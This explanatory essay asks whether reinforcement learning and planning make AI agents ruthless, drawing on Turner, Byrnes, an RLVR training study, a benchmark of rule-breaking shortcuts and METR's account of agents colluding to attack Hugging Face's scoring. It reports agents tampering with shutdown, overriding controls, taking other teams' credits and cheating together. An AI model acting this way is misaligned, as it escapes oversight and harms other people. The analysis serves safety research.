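Rewarding a lead doesn't guarantee that an agent will want one. Turner made this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), after his work on POWER. In many kinds of reinforcement learning, reward is a number that tells the training program how strongly to reinforce what the network just did. A common rule is roughly:

change to the network = learning rate × reward × the direction that makes the last action more likely

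The network doesn't have to know about the reward or want it for this rule to work. Suppose a hunter waits for its partner, catches a stag and gets 4 points, so the program makes waiting more likely. The hunter might be learning to want points, stags or company, or it might just be forming a habit of waiting. All of these fit its training equally well. But if someone later offers 5 points for a hare, a hunter that wants points will leave its partner, while one that wants company will stay.

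By the same reasoning, an agent might turn down an easy source of reward because it expected the experience to change its goals, as people turn down drugs they would enjoy. Turner's argument implies that rewarding an agent for winning needn't make it spiteful, but it isn't reassuring in general, because it also implies that an agent rewarded for the group's total needn't become kind. That agent might instead learn to appear helpful whenever someone is checking.

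The argument is also weaker for an agent that chooses its actions by predicting how much reward each will bring, because it does aim at reward, or at its own estimate of it.

### The argument that planning makes agents ruthless

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, which Byrnes published in February 2026, is about agents that learn from rewards and plan ahead. Byrnes argues that an AI couldn't run a company for years or invent a new science by acting at random. To find the right actions, he thinks, it must in practice either search for ones that bring about the results it wants or imitate people.

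An AI that searches for the best way to meet its objective tends to ignore limits that people take for granted. If the objective is for someone to be happy, a thorough search will include the option of drugging them by force. If the objective penalizes lying, the AI may learn only that getting caught is bad. Byrnes says anyone who worked with these algorithms before language models became popular will have seen them behave like this. Human brains also learn from rewards and plan, but he thinks evolution gave most people social instincts that keep them from being ruthless. He hopes to find an equivalent for AI and says nobody has one yet.

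An AI trained to imitate people is milder by default because people are mostly not ruthless. Byrnes thinks that language models get nearly all their abilities from learning to predict human writing, and very little from the reinforcement learning that follows. He therefore doesn't take their good behaviour as evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. He argues that an AI would have to rely on search to get far beyond what people know, whether it was a modified language model or something new.

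*Instrumentality makes agents agenty* gives a related reason to expect a difference. An agent that gets a reward only after thousands of moves must learn a policy made up almost entirely of intermediate steps. A model that predicts text is graded immediately, so it has no apparent reason to learn preparatory steps in the outside world.

### Objections and replies

One reader of the essay objected that people plan, invent things and still care about each other, so a good enough imitation of people should do the same. Byrnes replied that language models imitate what people know better than how they learn. A model can write like someone who has never studied a branch of mathematics, or like someone who has studied it for a month, but he doesn't think it learns the process by which a person gets from the first state to the second.

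Byrnes imagines millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for thousands of years. People got from the Stone Age to modern industry without outside help. To do the same, the models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Errors would build up if they kept whatever seemed right. If they instead kept whatever worked, success would in time replace human writing as the main influence on them, and Byrnes expects their niceness to disappear as the influence of human writing faded.

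Another reader suggested that developers could keep training a model's character while it learned. People do something like this when they use their existing values to interpret new experiences, or notice that achieving a smaller goal has damaged something they care about. Byrnes answered that character training works because people who write that they will be honest usually are honest. A model that had moved far enough from human writing might no longer connect saying it will be honest with being honest. A separate judge that never changed would avoid this problem, but a strongly optimised model would learn to fool it.

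Another suggestion was to have equally capable AIs judge each other, much as people's opinions of one another may have helped make us kind. Byrnes doubts that this would favour sincere kindness, because a ruthless agent can copy any act of kindness that benefits it. Evolution did produce real affection, and he thinks this is partly because it had no way to give us a direct drive to have many grandchildren. He also thinks people are too bad at long-term planning to have made good use of such a drive.

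Byrnes makes a good case that starting out mild won't by itself keep an agent mild through unlimited training for results. Something else might, though, because developers can also train against harm, and his replies describe ways this might fail. The Prisoner's Dilemma gives his worry some support, because an agent's behaviour there stays the same as the weight it puts on others falls from 1 to just above 1/3, and then changes completely. If training gradually reduced that weight, tests of behaviour might not detect the decline until it was almost too late.

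### What happened during one model's training

Language models already go through reinforcement learning, so researchers can check whether it makes them more inclined to seek power. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 saved versions of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and code.

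Each version responded to the same 76 written scenarios about things like avoiding shutdown, hacking, making copies of itself and hiding bad behaviour. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response expressed the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

| Point in training | Responses with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of answers | 38.2% |
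| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Between imitation training and the final version, the model stopped producing such reasoning in 13 scenarios and started in 3. The rate also fell from 35.5 to 22.4 percent in a larger model in the same family. A researcher who stopped at step 200 would have reached the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning from one who looked only at the final version.

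The height of the peak is uncertain. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 percent of responses at step 200, compared with 88 percent at the end. The experimenters also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. If later versions of the model used more of those tokens for preliminary reasoning, the judges may have seen less of each final answer.

Even so, the result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model more ruthless. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training may have narrowed the model's behaviour to the kinds of reasoning that solved the problems. Seizing resources doesn't help to solve an equation, so the training didn't reward it. Byrnes is concerned about AIs that pursue long projects in the real world, where seizing resources might help a great deal.

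### Shortcuts at work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested what models do rather than what they write about. They gave agents seven ordinary jobs on a simulated computer. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke a rule:

- keeping a cloud service within budget, or taking credits from another team without approval;
- pausing a software release for maintenance, or overriding the maintenance controls;
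- submitting an analysis before a machine closes down, or tampering with the shutdown;
- saving a training run before it ends, or disabling the cost controls that end it;
- queuing a job under the assigned account, or using somebody else's privileged one;
- handing over support notes through the approved channel, or hiding notes for later;
- fixing an audit by reconciling the accounts, or moving money from a restricted reserve.

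The budget job comes closest to aggression, because the agent gains by taking another team's credits. No one told the agents to take the shortcut, and they had to discover it themselves.

Each of ten models did every job three times in each of eight versions, for 168 samples per model. They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 samples, or 5.1 percent. *Instrumental Choices* gives these rates for each model:

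| Model | Shortcuts taken in 168 samples | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 6.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 7 | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 | 2.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3 | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0% |

Both of Claude Sonnet 4.6's cases look like scoring errors. In each, the agent followed the official procedure and refused to tamper with anything, but the software seems to have misclassified a command that read a file as one that wrote to it. The budget job produced 37 of the 86 cases.

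### What made shortcuts more common

The eight versions differed in only a few respects, and each covers 210 samples.

| Version | Took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Standard: shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Someone is watching | 6 |
| The rule is vague | 14 |
| Success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, and the agent won't carry over to another session | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed | 17 |
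| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Official procedure blocked | 37 |

Agents almost never took a shortcut that was allowed but useless, which suggests that they took other shortcuts because those helped. When the official procedure was available, it worked about 96 percent of the time, so a shortcut could add little to the chance of success, and even a slight reluctance to break rules would be enough to prevent it. Blocking the procedure made the shortcut far more valuable, and the rate at which agents took it rose from 1.9 to 17.6 percent. Similarly, the coffee robot has little reason to attack anyone if asking politely works nearly as well.

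This also helps explain why raising the stakes had no effect. An agent that can do a vital job honestly doesn't need to cheat. High stakes might matter much more when the agent can't do the job honestly, but none of the eight versions combined these conditions.

Most agents tried the official procedure first. In one blocked version of the budget job, GLM 5.1 and GPT-5.5 both cut costs and asked for an extension, but were still 500 credits short. GLM 5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 explained that it would need approval for a transfer and left the job unfinished. An agent willing to use any means would have taken the credits, as long as it expected no serious consequences.

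Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran a small follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three jobs that produced the most shortcuts. With the official procedure blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 samples. Reminding them to report problems rather than break rules, stating the particular rule in the prompt, and letting them finish the job by reporting the obstacle each reduced this to 4. One agent reported the obstacle only after overriding the controls and completing the release.

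Models could have behaved well because they suspected a test, but they clearly mentioned the possibility of a test in only 11 transcripts. In 10 of those, the agent did not take the shortcut. Some models may have suspected a test without writing it down.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a very different mixture of behaviour when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing many agents separately on hacking problems, some of which were impossible to solve as intended. The agents discovered they could leave messages for each other and began to cheat together. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) puts the number of agents at around 1,200.

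Most agents shared what they found even when this didn't help with their own task. METR noticed no agents trying to free-ride on others' work, and only a small minority of the messages involved explicit trades of favours. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt but might teach the others something.

One such agent still had a lot of computing budget left and worried about throwing away its chance. After the others urged it to go ahead, it concluded that its own prospects might already be close to zero and called the sacrifice rational. A second agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. It decided to keep its promise after a third agent told it that its attempt was already spoiled and that the result could save hundreds of others. METR couldn't confirm that the second agent went through with the experiment.

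The hope of a returned favour doesn't explain these decisions, since an agent can't receive one after its run has ended. But the sacrifices may have been small. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By running the experiment, it gives up 0.02 expected successes of its own and adds 3 among the others. It would do this even if it cared only a hundredth as much about another agent's success as about its own.

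The agents also lost little by helping, because one agent's success did not prevent another's. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, contrasts them with the agents in Anthropic's turf war, which had incompatible instructions. The older models there mostly settled the conflict by force.

The agents showed far less concern for Hugging Face. METR had AI models classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. In that classification, 97 agents wanted information about how the tests were scored, or access to the scoring system, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task but rarely stopped for that reason. In one exception, an agent asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to some data. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation, and the first agent obeyed. When agents care about their own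 group, their aggression against outsiders can be worse, because each member has more reasons to join in and gets more help when it does.

METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. The quotations from individual agents are therefore better evidence than the counts, though people chose which quotations to report.

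### Where the altruism might come from

In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin suggests three possible reasons why agents work together. Training them to be agreeable may make them give in to pressure, they may learn solidarity from the many examples in human writing, and some may have trained together for a shared reward.

Pressure could explain why one agent tried to delay, but not why so many agents shared discoveries without anyone insisting. Training on human writing could explain both, and so could training with a shared reward. In other situations, an agent that learned solidarity from human writing might extend it to a stranger, while one that learned it from a shared reward might help only those it regarded as teammates.

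Only the developer has the information needed to find out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to let outside researchers run the models involved and examine their training data. The researchers could then investigate which motives led to an incident and how training had produced them. Until somebody does this, the sacrifices are evidence that these agents did not simply want to pass their own tests, but we can't tell from them what the agents wanted instead.

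### What changes under stronger optimisation

An agent can become more dangerous without any change in its goals if it gets better at finding plans. Suppose one in every hundred plans it can think of harms somebody and scores higher than any harmless plan. The agent thinks of some plans at random and carries out the highest-scoring one.

| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a harmful one |
|---|---|
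| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

An agent that gave the harm more weight than the extra gain would never choose a harmful plan, however many plans it considered. An agent without that priority would look almost the same if both considered only a few plans. A low rate of harm in a test is therefore more reassuring if the agent found the harmful option and rejected it. GPT-5.5 did this in the budget job, where it mentioned the transfer and explained why it would not make it.

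A perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out rare shortcuts. A model that takes none in 168 samples might still take them up to about 1.8 percent of the time, or 18,000 times in a million jobs. The test also lasted minutes and involved no other agents, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face had days to work and many other agents to help them.

That episode resembles a very short version of Byrnes's sealed world. Many copies of similar models worked together for days, built on each other's discoveries and invented their own ways of organising. They did not become indifferent to one another, but they were not retrained during that time. If a developer later trained models on the attempts that passed, the training would reinforce everything that had helped them pass, including any break-in that the scoring did not detect.
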